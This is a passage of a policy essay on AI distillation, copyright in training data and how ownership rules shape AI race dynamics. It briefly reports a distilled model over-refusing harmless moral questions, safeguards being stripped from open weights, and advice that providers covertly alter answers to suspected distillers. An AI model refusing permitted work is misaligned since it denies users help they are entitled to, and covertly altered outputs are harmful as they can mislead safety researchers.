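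Other results are mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that under one kind of attack, a distilled model leaked private information 50 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for an ordinary model trained to follow instructions. But the distilled model also refused 32 percent of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5 percent for the ordinary one. *ThinkSafe* (2026) found that learning from a different family of models occasionally improved safety but consistently harmed reasoning.

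A developer can also distil safety on purpose. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher model so cautious that it refused nearly all harmless requests. The student model learned the safety behaviour without becoming overcautious.

A distilled model's safeguards therefore depend largely on whether its developer tries to keep or replace them, and a company hurrying to match a rival's coding scores has little commercial reason to do so. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) names Zhipu as a company that distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China reported that users could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars, because its weights are public. Even if distillation had preserved the original models' refusals perfectly, they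 would offer little protection in this case.

### Where the legal routes break

A provider that brings a trade-secret claim has to explain how an answer any paying customer can get is secret. A distiller can say that it bought access to a product and studied how it works, which trade-secret law permits. The provider can reply that the secret is the ability behind the answers, which it never released. Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, says no published decision settles the question.

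The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which the defendants used a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. A federal appeals court held that although anyone could look up a single quote, collecting so many by machine might be misappropriation. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to distillation. But the quotes came from a secret database, so by collecting enough of them the defendants had copied part of it, whereas a student model has different weights from its teacher. Providers have a stronger case over hidden reasoning, because they withhold it from customers.

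Distillation is also hard to prove, because developers send rivals' models large numbers of prompts to check their own models' answers too, and this can look the same from outside. If the student model's weights are public, thousands of companies may be using them without knowing where the model's abilities came from. The law applies to people who knew or had reason to know about a misappropriation, but it's unclear how much a startup must find out about a model it downloads.

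Henderson and Lemley's doubts about terms of use apply to contract claims, and American providers would also have to enforce any judgment in China. Copyright claims are even weaker, because providers probably hold no copyright in their models' answers.

Computer-access law looks more promising when someone lied to get an account. CNAS says that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud and may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't violate the act merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. So a customer who uses a genuine account to train a competing model may have broken only a contract. Prosecutors would also struggle to bring defendants in China to court.

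The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to it, but the department doesn't currently treat answering a company's prompts as an export of a controlled item, according to CNAS. Zhipu was already on the list, yet the security agencies say it had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026. CNAS recommends an emergency order from the president that would bar American firms from providing AI services to designated companies and freeze those companies' assets if they persisted. As of mid-October, the government had put no company on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

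### The bills and the argument over a ban

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) on 15 April. It would require an assessment of foreign extraction from closed American models within 180 days and a report to Congress within 210, according to PolicyRisk's summary. It would also give developers a confidential way to share information with the Commerce Department. FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill, says the bill would create a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" and allow the companies behind the extraction to be placed on the Entity List and sanctioned.

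The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill 43–0 on 22 April. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to pass it. The bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed in October, is milder. It would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) points out in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that has helped AI advance. This first step may be the hardest part of NIST's work.

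Supporters of restrictions want to protect developers' returns. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford argues that companies that must recover billions in training costs can't compete on price with rivals that avoided those costs by distilling. Whitesides argues on safety grounds that every month of delay for China is a month to build safeguards. The delay helps only if the leading companies use the time to build them.

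A provider may also be reluctant to act alone, because the distiller is a paying customer. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) includes this income in its model of an established company and a distilling competitor. Xu reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' requests for trillions of tokens. If one provider refuses the business and others accept it, the distillers will switch providers, which is a good argument for a rule common to all providers.

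The case against a broad ban is that distillation is also used to compress models and make research affordable. Lambert's team, for instance, used synthetic data to build the fully open Olmo 3. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. A ban on only unauthorised distillation would allow these uses, but it would let the leading providers decide who may learn from their models, and they already forbid customers from building competing ones. H.R. 8283 largely avoids this problem by targeting foreign entities.

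A ban might also achieve little. Lawfare dismissed the White House's plan as "governmental fist-shaking." Lambert thinks that stopping distillation completely is almost impossible while providers sell access to their models, and that restricting chip sales would do far more.

Critics also accuse the American companies of inconsistency. Many authors, artists and news organisations are suing them for training on their work without permission or payment. The companies distil one another's models as well. Elon Musk testified this year that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own.

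If a company may train on a copyrighted novel because its model learns from the book without replacing it, the company can't easily call it theft when others train on its model's uncopyrighted answers. It can point to the fake accounts and argue that a distilled model competes directly with its teacher, although many of the authors suing say that AI competes with them too. The safety argument doesn't depend on this dispute, because a student model with dangerous abilities and no safeguards is just as dangerous even if its teacher's developer behaved badly.

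### Hiding the reasoning

Because the law offers little protection, providers rely mainly on technical defences, especially hiding their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats protecting the exact reasoning as a matter of cyber safety. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract this reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures don't measure how much worse the defences make distillers' models.

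O'Shei, a software developer, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise models that work on their own. A model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe how it reached an answer, but it often contains the first sign that something is going wrong. If customers can't see it, they may not notice a mistake until the model has acted on it, for example by deleting the wrong files.

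Outside researchers also lose material when developers hide their models' reasoning. Some prominent early research relied on the reasoning that Google's Gemini displayed before Google hid it, probably for fear of distillation, according to Lambert. Researchers can study open-weight models instead, but many of those were distilled from other models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that whether one distilled model refused a harmful request depended heavily on the opening sentence of its reasoning. In an open-weight OpenAI model, the decision developed more gradually. The distilled model may have learned to produce text that looks like deliberation but only partly functions as deliberation. If so, safety findings about it might not apply to the closed models that most people use.

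The security agencies also advise companies to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. This could mislead safety researchers, who may look like distillers because they often send a model thousands of similar prompts. Unlike a researcher whose account is blocked, one who receives altered answers might not know to complain and could publish false results about the model's safety.

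## Copyright in training data: costs, entry and the pace of development

AI developers now want to protect models that they trained on other people's work, and the owners of that work are filing more and more lawsuits. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counted 138 American cases at the end of August, up from 65 in the previous December's map.

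How copyright law treats training data will affect AI development as well as authors' incomes. If developers have to pay for the data, its price helps determine who can afford to build a model. If the law treats a model's weights as containing the works it learned from, publishing the weights could itself infringe copyright. And if owners can refuse permission altogether, copyright might slow AI development, which some people would welcome on safety grounds.

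### Four acts of copying

A developer may copy a work at four points. The first is when it obtains the work, perhaps by buying it, crawling the web or downloading it from a pirate library. It then makes more copies while cleaning the data and training the model on it. The finished weights may also contain parts of the work in a form that the model can reproduce. Finally, the model may output some of the work to a user.

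A court can find one of these acts lawful and another unlawful. A company that buys a novel, scans it and trains on the scan starts from a lawful copy, but its model may still reproduce a chapter on request. Another company may download the same novel illegally and train a model that never reproduces any of it.

American courts usually decide these cases under fair use. They weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original. Copying for a new purpose, which courts call transformative, is more likely to be fair.

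### The American rulings

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) describes. He considered training highly transformative because the model learned from the books to write something else, and the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work. He treated the library as a separate use, since Anthropic had downloaded millions of books that it could have bought and kept them whether or not it trained on them. Anthropic also bought printed books and scanned them, and Alsup did not object to that.

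Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts this at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books, four times the usual legal minimum of $750. At the legal maximum for deliberate infringement, $150,000 per work, the total would have been about $72 billion. Anthropic had announced a $13 billion funding round days before the terms became public, so it could afford the settlement. It is paying in instalments until September 2027. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists three appeals, two of them about lawyers' fees.

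The $1.5 billion settlement released Anthropic from the authors' claims about past downloading and copying, but it didn't include a licence. The authors can still sue over Claude's outputs and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after Alsup's decision, but he was much less sympathetic to developers. He thought a model could flood the market with competing books and so discourage people from writing, even if it never copied a sentence. Alsup had rejected this argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. The authors suing Meta lost because they had offered no real evidence of such flooding. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarizes the ruling as holding that training is usually not fair use, and attributes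 Meta's win to "poor lawyering".

The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. A unanimous panel of the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) in September 2026. ROSS, a startup, built a search engine for lawyers and trained it on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor. The memos paired legal questions with passages from court opinions, and the contractor took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw service. The court agreed with the trial judge that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. It held that the use wasn't fair because ROSS used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and aspired to compete directly with Westlaw.

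ROSS's system only retrieved passages from existing opinions, and the court noted that it was "not a generative AI". *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) pointed out before the ruling that the headnotes were also less creative than novels. Even so, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for a group that represents copyright owners, expects the court's reasoning to hurt other developers. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) objects that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The ruling probably matters most for products that answer the same questions as their sources, such as a chatbot that summarises the news. A general model trained on a novel competes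 less directly with that novel.

Judges also disagree about whether a lost licence fee counts as harm. The trial judge in the ROSS case held that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", according to Ballard Spahr (2025). Alsup and Chhabria both rejected that argument about books as circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law already entitles them to one. But American courts sometimes count harm to a licensing market that exists or is likely to develop. The more deals large developers sign, the easier it becomes to show that such a market exists, and the harder it may be for a small developer to argue that it needn't pay.

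Several larger cases are still open. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that news publishers suing over 10.8 million works were waiting in early November for a ruling on fair use. At the Anthropic settlement's price per work, a settlement covering all of them would total $32 billion. The US Justice Department has backed OpenAI and Microsoft. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely wasn't.

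Music publishers' claims against Anthropic are also undecided. The judge seemed open to the fair use defence at one October hearing, then called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" at another, as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. In November a judge dismissed a separate suit over more than 20,000 songs, but Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* notes that the publishers may amend it.

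### Rules in other countries

Several other governments have written, or tried to write, general rules in advance. Such rules give developers more certainty than fair use does, but they differ widely.

| Place | Can owners refuse commercial training? | Do owners get paid? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Only if the use isn't fair | By agreement, or after a lawsuit |
| European Union | Yes, by opting out | If they opt out and then sell a licence |
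| Japan | Usually not | Usually not |
| United Kingdom | Yes, if the training happens there | By agreement |
| India (proposal) | No | Yes, from developers' revenue |

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which means automated analysis to find patterns. Copyright owners can opt out, using a notice that software can read if the work is online. They can't opt out of a separate exception for scientific research by universities and similar bodies.

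The EU's Court of Justice hasn't yet decided whether the exception covers generative AI. In November its Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, gave an opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, thinks that training involves copying protected works. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, explains that Szpunar nevertheless thinks the exception usually permits this copying, unless the developer used obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. He was stricter about chatbots that look up articles while answering a question. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that these could infringe if their answers let readers skip the article or if they got past a paywall.

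The judges often follow such opinions, but this one may not settle much about training. Szpunar called his views on training provisional and advised the court not to answer the questions about it, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles.

An opt-out is less useful to an owner who can't risk using it. A news site that depends on Google for its readers, for example, may not dare to opt out. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) criticises the opinion for assuming that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, although no competition authority has found that they can.

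Japan has one of the most permissive rules on training data. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed people to use works for purposes other than enjoying what the works express, including data analysis, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. A developer that trained a model specifically to imitate one illustrator might fall outside the rule, but ordinary training generally doesn't require permission or payment.

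British law permits text and data analysis only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's. Musicians, writers and film-makers campaigned against it, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option. Commercial developers who train in Britain still need permission.

A committee appointed by India's government proposed a compulsory licence in December 2025. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and copyright owners couldn't refuse. Developers would pay a share of their revenue to a single collecting body, which would distribute it to the owners. This would avoid millions of negotiations, but somebody would have to set the rate and divide the money without knowing how much each work contributed to a model. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association,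 dissented and asked instead for an exception that would let developers train without paying.

### Are the weights a copy?

Two European courts reached apparently opposite conclusions about weights within a week of each other in November 2025.

In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that generates pictures. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But it held that Stable Diffusion wasn't one, because the model didn't store or reproduce Getty's pictures. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

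The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Because ChatGPT produced the lyrics in response to simple prompts, the regional court concluded that the models must contain them. It didn't matter to the court that the lyrics existed only as numbers spread through the network, since a machine could extract them. The court also held that the text and data mining exception didn't help OpenAI, because memorising a song isn't part of analysing it. This was a first-instance decision, open to appeal.

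The two outcomes are easier to reconcile if each depends on whether the model has memorised a particular work. Stable Diffusion was trained on around two billion pictures, and its weights take up a few gigabytes. That is a couple of bytes per picture, far too little to store them all, though a model can still memorise a few that appear many times in its training data.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation by giving a model 50 tokens from a book and calculating the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50. A model with a 50 percent chance of getting them all right must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6 percent on average, which is hard to explain by luck. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reached that 50 percent threshold for 42 percent of the first Harry Potter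 book. The figure was 0.13 percent for a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, so the same weights could be a copy of one book and not of another.

American courts might well reach the same result, since US law defines a copy broadly enough to include one that people can read only with a machine's help. Alsup assumed that Claude's weights held compressed copies of the authors' books and still ruled that the training was fair use, partly because Anthropic had used software to keep copied passages from reaching users.

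Open-weight developers can't rely on that reason, because people who download a model can run it without any such software. If the weights contain a copy, every download makes another, and copyright owners have a separate right to control distribution. The hosting site could also be liable, as could a university that improves the model and uploads its own version. Not knowing that they were infringing generally wouldn't excuse them under US copyright law.

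Meta's victory shows that open-weight developers can win in court, because Llama's weights were public. Chhabria noted that even prompts designed to extract the plaintiffs' books produced no more than about 50 words. A developer can also reduce memorisation by removing repeated copies of a work from its training data. But people in any country can download public weights, so a cautious developer has to satisfy the strictest court, and keeping the weights private is simpler. Private weights would make copying harder to measure, since researchers could measure it so precisely in Llama only because Meta had published the weights.

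Copyright remedies also become more drastic if a model's weights count as a copy of its training data, since American courts can order infringing copies destroyed. Anthropic's settlement required the company to destroy the pirated files but not its models.

### What licences cost, and who can pay

Many owners now sell AI companies access to their work. OpenAI's 2024 deal with News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit $60 million a year, and Amazon agreed to pay *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. In late 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 to license each book for three years, with half going to the author. These prices cover different rights, and some buyers also wanted fresh material or reliable access, which fair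 use doesn't provide.

At HarperCollins's price, 100,000 books would cost $500 million, or about $167 million a year. The table applies this cost to three invented organisations and compares it with a charge of 2 percent of revenue, loosely modelled on India's proposal.

| | Frontier developer | Small company | University project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual budget | $10 billion | $200 million | $5 million |
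| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $30 million | None |
| Price per book | $167 million, 1.7% of budget | $167 million, 83% of budget | $167 million, 33 times the budget |
| Share of revenue | $400 million, 4% of budget | $0.6 million, 0.3% of budget | Nothing |

How copyright owners charge matters more for competition than the total cost of copyright. If owners charged a price per book, the bill would take most of the small company's budget but very little of the frontier developer's. If they charged a share of revenue instead, the frontier developer would pay more than twice as much, and the others could still afford to take part.

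The small company could instead license fewer books and accept a weaker model, or start from someone else's open-weight model without handling the books. The second option is much riskier if the weights count as a copy. Universities may qualify for a research exception in Europe or a stronger fair use defence in America, but these may not cover a company that later wants to sell the result.

Finding the owners may be less of an obstacle than Heller and Eisenberg's theory suggests. The administrator of the Anthropic settlement identified nearly 600,000 potential claimants, and owners had claimed 91 percent of the books by April. It expected expenses of about $15 million, or $31 per book, which is about 1 percent of the $3,000 payment. Copyright owners are unusually easy to find for books, though. The settlement covered only books with a standard identifying number and a registered copyright,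 and most web pages have neither. A class action also binds owners who never reply, whereas an ordinary licence needs each owner's agreement.

Owners can also refuse to license their work at any price. Thomson Reuters refused to license its headnotes to ROSS because ROSS was a competitor, according to the ABA Journal. Gaessler and colleagues found the same behaviour among owners of very valuable patents. A startup may also close before the courts decide whether its copying was legal. ROSS shut down in early 2021, more than five years before the appeal ruling, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit and the difficulty of raising money during it.

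### Closed websites and missing descriptions

Website owners can discourage copying without going to court. Many sites have a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of the site that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, should avoid. In *Consent in Crisis*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) examined 14,000 web domains, focusing on sites that supply three widely used training datasets. In one year, restrictions came to cover about 5 percent of the text in one of the datasets, C4, and more than 28 percent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4.

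Obeying robots.txt is voluntary, so these figures measure what owners asked for, and developers may have kept collecting the data anyway. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites and testing a system that charges crawlers for each page.

These restrictions favour companies that collected their data early. An established developer keeps the pages it copied in 2022, while a newcomer finds many of the same sites closed. Academics and archives tend to obey the notices. Site owners often block all crawlers because they can't easily distinguish a researcher from a company. Large developers can also buy access, as Google did from Reddit.

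Lawsuits also give developers a reason not to describe their data. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first Llama model listed Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, as training data. Authors cited this when they sued Meta in July. Eleven days later, Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. Meta must have written most of that paper before the suit, so it had probably foreseen the legal risk. It may also have wanted to hide its methods from competitors.

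More direct testimony comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that had distributed Books3 as part of a larger dataset. In 2025 its director, Stella Biderman, wrote that researchers at some companies had told the group that lawsuits were the reason they couldn't publish work on data. Her account is second-hand and EleutherAI has an interest in the issue, but it is what you'd expect when a list of training data can become evidence in a claim worth billions. This silence hurts safety research because outsiders can't check whether a model learned a dangerous skill from its training data, or whether that data included the answers to a safety test. Laws that force developers to disclose their data counter the incentive to stay silent.

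### Copyright as a brake on AI

Some people who worry about advanced AI see strict copyright as a useful obstacle to its development. Legislators have struggled to agree on direct limits on AI, but copyright law already exists, applies to the largest developers and carries heavy penalties. If developers had to stop and negotiate for their data, the world might have more time to prepare for advanced AI.

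AI companies make almost the same prediction, but as a warning. OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that the race for AI would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use copyrighted data freely and Americans couldn't. ROSS called fair use in AI training "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026).

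Both sides probably exaggerate the effect of having to pay. Suppose each developer's budget triples every year and licences take the shares in the table's price-per-book row. The frontier developer would reach any given level of other spending less than a week later than without the bill. Even a bill ten times larger would delay it by only two months. The small company, left with a sixth of its budget, would fall about 20 months behind. Fees like these wouldn't give safety work much more time or end America's lead, but they would stop a lot of smaller developers from catching up.

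Perhaps the best safety argument for high fees is that a field with fewer developers might be easier to regulate. But the developers left would be those that could afford the fees, whether or not they were cautious. The fees would also exclude universities and non-profits, which publish more of their work and have less reason to rush.

Refusals to license and court orders could cause longer delays than licensing fees. If a court ordered a leading developer to destroy its weights and retrain without certain works, the developer might lose months and a great deal of money. Courts have been reluctant to issue such orders, and a developer facing one would have a strong reason to settle. Copyright gives owners the power to stop AI development, but those who have sued mostly want to be paid and would usually give up that power for money.

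Copyright also restricts the wrong things if the aim is safety. It protects novels, songs and journalism most strongly, and it doesn't protect facts or methods at all. A developer could comply with every copyright rule and still produce a dangerous model. For example, a model can learn to break into computers from freely licensed code, technical manuals and its own practice attempts during reinforcement learning.

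A strict copyright law matters less if developers can train in another country. Getty, for example, couldn't show that Stability had trained its model in Britain, and the court then held that bringing in the finished model was lawful. A company could similarly train in Japan. The EU has tried to close this gap. Under its AI Act, it expects companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU to respect opt-outs wherever they trained them. That gives the EU some influence, but only over developers who want European customers. Moving data centres abroad could also put them beyond the reach of safety inspectors.

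Developers can also avoid copyright suits by training on openly licensed and public-domain text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal et al., 2025) is an eight-terabyte collection of such text. Two small models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which had used similar amounts of computing power. This is evidence that a developer can build a useful model without asking copyright owners for permission. It doesn't show that such a model can match the frontier, because both were well behind the best small models of 2025, which had trained on far more data.

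Synthetic data is the more likely substitute for companies trying to catch up. A developer that can't afford 100,000 books can pay for answers from a model already trained on them. Strict rules on books would therefore push more developers towards distillation, which risks losing safeguards, and make them depend on the few companies that could afford the books.

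## How ownership rules change the incentive to race

Licence fees and closed websites help determine which companies can build frontier models, but ownership rules also affect how fast those companies go. A right that stops rivals from copying can lengthen the leader's lead, giving it more time to be careful. The same right can also make finishing first more valuable, which gives every company a reason to hurry. Researchers have modelled both effects, but their models of AI races don't explicitly include IP law, so applying them requires judging how a legal change would alter the lead and the stakes.

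### Races for a patent

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled a race in which several firms look for the same invention and only the first to find it gets a patent. Each firm chooses how much to spend on research, and spending more raises its chance of succeeding in any given month.

In the simplest case, a firm's chance of making the discovery at any given moment is proportional to its spending, and neither firm minds waiting. A firm that spends x against a rival that spends y then wins with probability x/(x + y). If the patent is worth 100, the firm expects to gain 100x/(x + y) − x. When each firm chooses the spending that maximizes its expected gain given what the other spends, both spend 25. If the patent is worth 200, both spend 50.

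How much firms spend on the race also depends on what the loser earns. If the winner would earn 100 and the runner-up 40, the firms compete only for the difference of 60, and each spends 15. An exclusive right therefore speeds up research partly by reducing what the runner-up earns.

With four firms and a prize of 100, each spends 18.75, so total spending rises from 50 to 75 even though each firm spends less. In Loury's model, firms commit their whole budget at the start. In Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980), firms pay as they go and stop once one of them wins, and extra rivals make each firm spend more.

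Firms in these models can't see how their rivals are doing. In papers from 1985 and 1987, Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied races in which they can. A follower that is far behind may give up, because the leader would respond to any extra effort by speeding up. The leader can then slow down. By this reasoning, a right that widens the lead could end the race, while a right that leaves the firms close together would keep both working as hard as they can.

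However, people who fall behind don't always give up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players chose in each round between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. The player who finished ahead won a prize, but a winner who had often chosen unsafe development was more likely to suffer a setback. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. The experiment doesn't test what happens when a player has no hope of catching up, because a player could fall behind by at most half a step per round. The setback also hurt only the winner, so players faced no risk of a shared disaster.

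Patents make being first more valuable than trade secrets do. A patent holder can shut out a rival who independently makes the same invention a week later, whereas under trade-secret law that rival can still sell it. AI developers rely mostly on trade secrets, so intellectual property law probably adds less to the stakes of their race than patent-race models would suggest. Most of the advantage of being first comes from customers, investors and a head start on the next model.

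### A race between two AI developers

Armstrong and colleagues added safety to a model of the race. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

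Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that team. With e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and with e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is high whenever the loser ends up much worse off than the winner, even if the teams don't hate each other. An exclusive right would raise enmity by widening that gap.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − D. By going just below that, it would win and expect a payoff of about s − D. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower expects s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays if

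s − D > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > D/e.

The leader's expected payoff is s, so it chooses the highest safety level that won't provoke a challenge. That level is D/e, capped at 1, and the risk of disaster is one minus this value. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent risk of disaster. The follower could overtake by dropping its safety level to 0.3, but its expected payoff would then be 0.3, the same as if it loses (0.6 × 0.5). The table shows what happens if stronger IP protection widens the lead, raises the stakes, or both.

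| Effect of protection | Lead D | Enmity e | Leader's safety level | Disaster risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Wider lead only | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Higher stakes only | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

Protection reduces the risk only if it increases the lead by a larger percentage than it increases enmity. In the last row, the lead grows by a third and enmity by 60 percent, so the race becomes more dangerous despite the larger lead. The lead would have to reach 0.48 to keep the risk at 40 percent.

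In some models, a wider lead can increase the risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rival states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But when hostility is high, a larger gap increases the risk because a desperate laggard may deploy whatever it has. Armstrong and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster.

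### When knowing more about a rival makes the race riskier

Armstrong and colleagues also compared three states of knowledge: teams that know nobody's capability, including their own; teams that know only their own; and teams that know everyone's. They drew each capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these disaster risks:

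| | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about either side's capability has an even chance of winning anyway, so cutting safety may spoil a win. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners, but a weak team wins only if the other is weak too, which is uncommon when capabilities vary widely. When all capabilities are public, even two very strong teams will cut corners if they are nearly level, which makes public information the most dangerous case in the top row. In the bottom row, capabilities vary so little that weak winners are common, and public information is safer than private.

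This result depends on the higher score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck with a number m, which sets how decisive a performance lead is. A team that leads by a score of k has odds of winning of e^(mk) to 1, where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time at m = 6 and about 52 percent at m = 1.

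Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive, with the switch at about m = 6 in their main example. When luck matters more, two evenly matched rivals gain little from cutting corners, and both become much more careful. Public information then lowers risk, because it also shows weak teams that they have no realistic chance of winning.

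In the two-country model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), racing gives less advantage when technological uncertainty is higher. A country that races while an equal rival pauses wins 82 percent of the time if uncertainty is 0.1, but only 54 percent if it is 1.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War history. The Soviet Union boasted about its missiles in 1957 without revealing how few it had, and the United States, fearing it was far behind, built missiles as fast as it could. Under the model, the Americans might have held back if the Soviet Union had shown convincing evidence of a large lead. Sputnik, by contrast, publicly revealed a close race, and the Americans hurried to launch their own satellite within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their four examples to fit the model's four scenarios, so the examples show how the mechanism could work but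 don't test it.

Nobody knows how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low while researchers are unsure what will work and rises as the goal gets closer. Around 1939, for example, American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important findings on nuclear fission, but the Americans began hiding theirs once a bomb looked feasible. If AI follows that pattern, disclosing capabilities would make the race safer early on and more dangerous near the end.

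### Bostrom on what developers should share

*Strategic implications of openness in AI development* reaches a similar conclusion about timing, but focuses on what developers share. Bostrom worries about openness late in the race, and his argument starts with the claim that sharing methods and code leaves developers differing mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the frontier. This step is weaker now that developers differ so much in computing power. A small laboratory that reads how a leading company trained its model still can't afford to repeat the work. But publication could bring the few companies with comparable budgets closer together.

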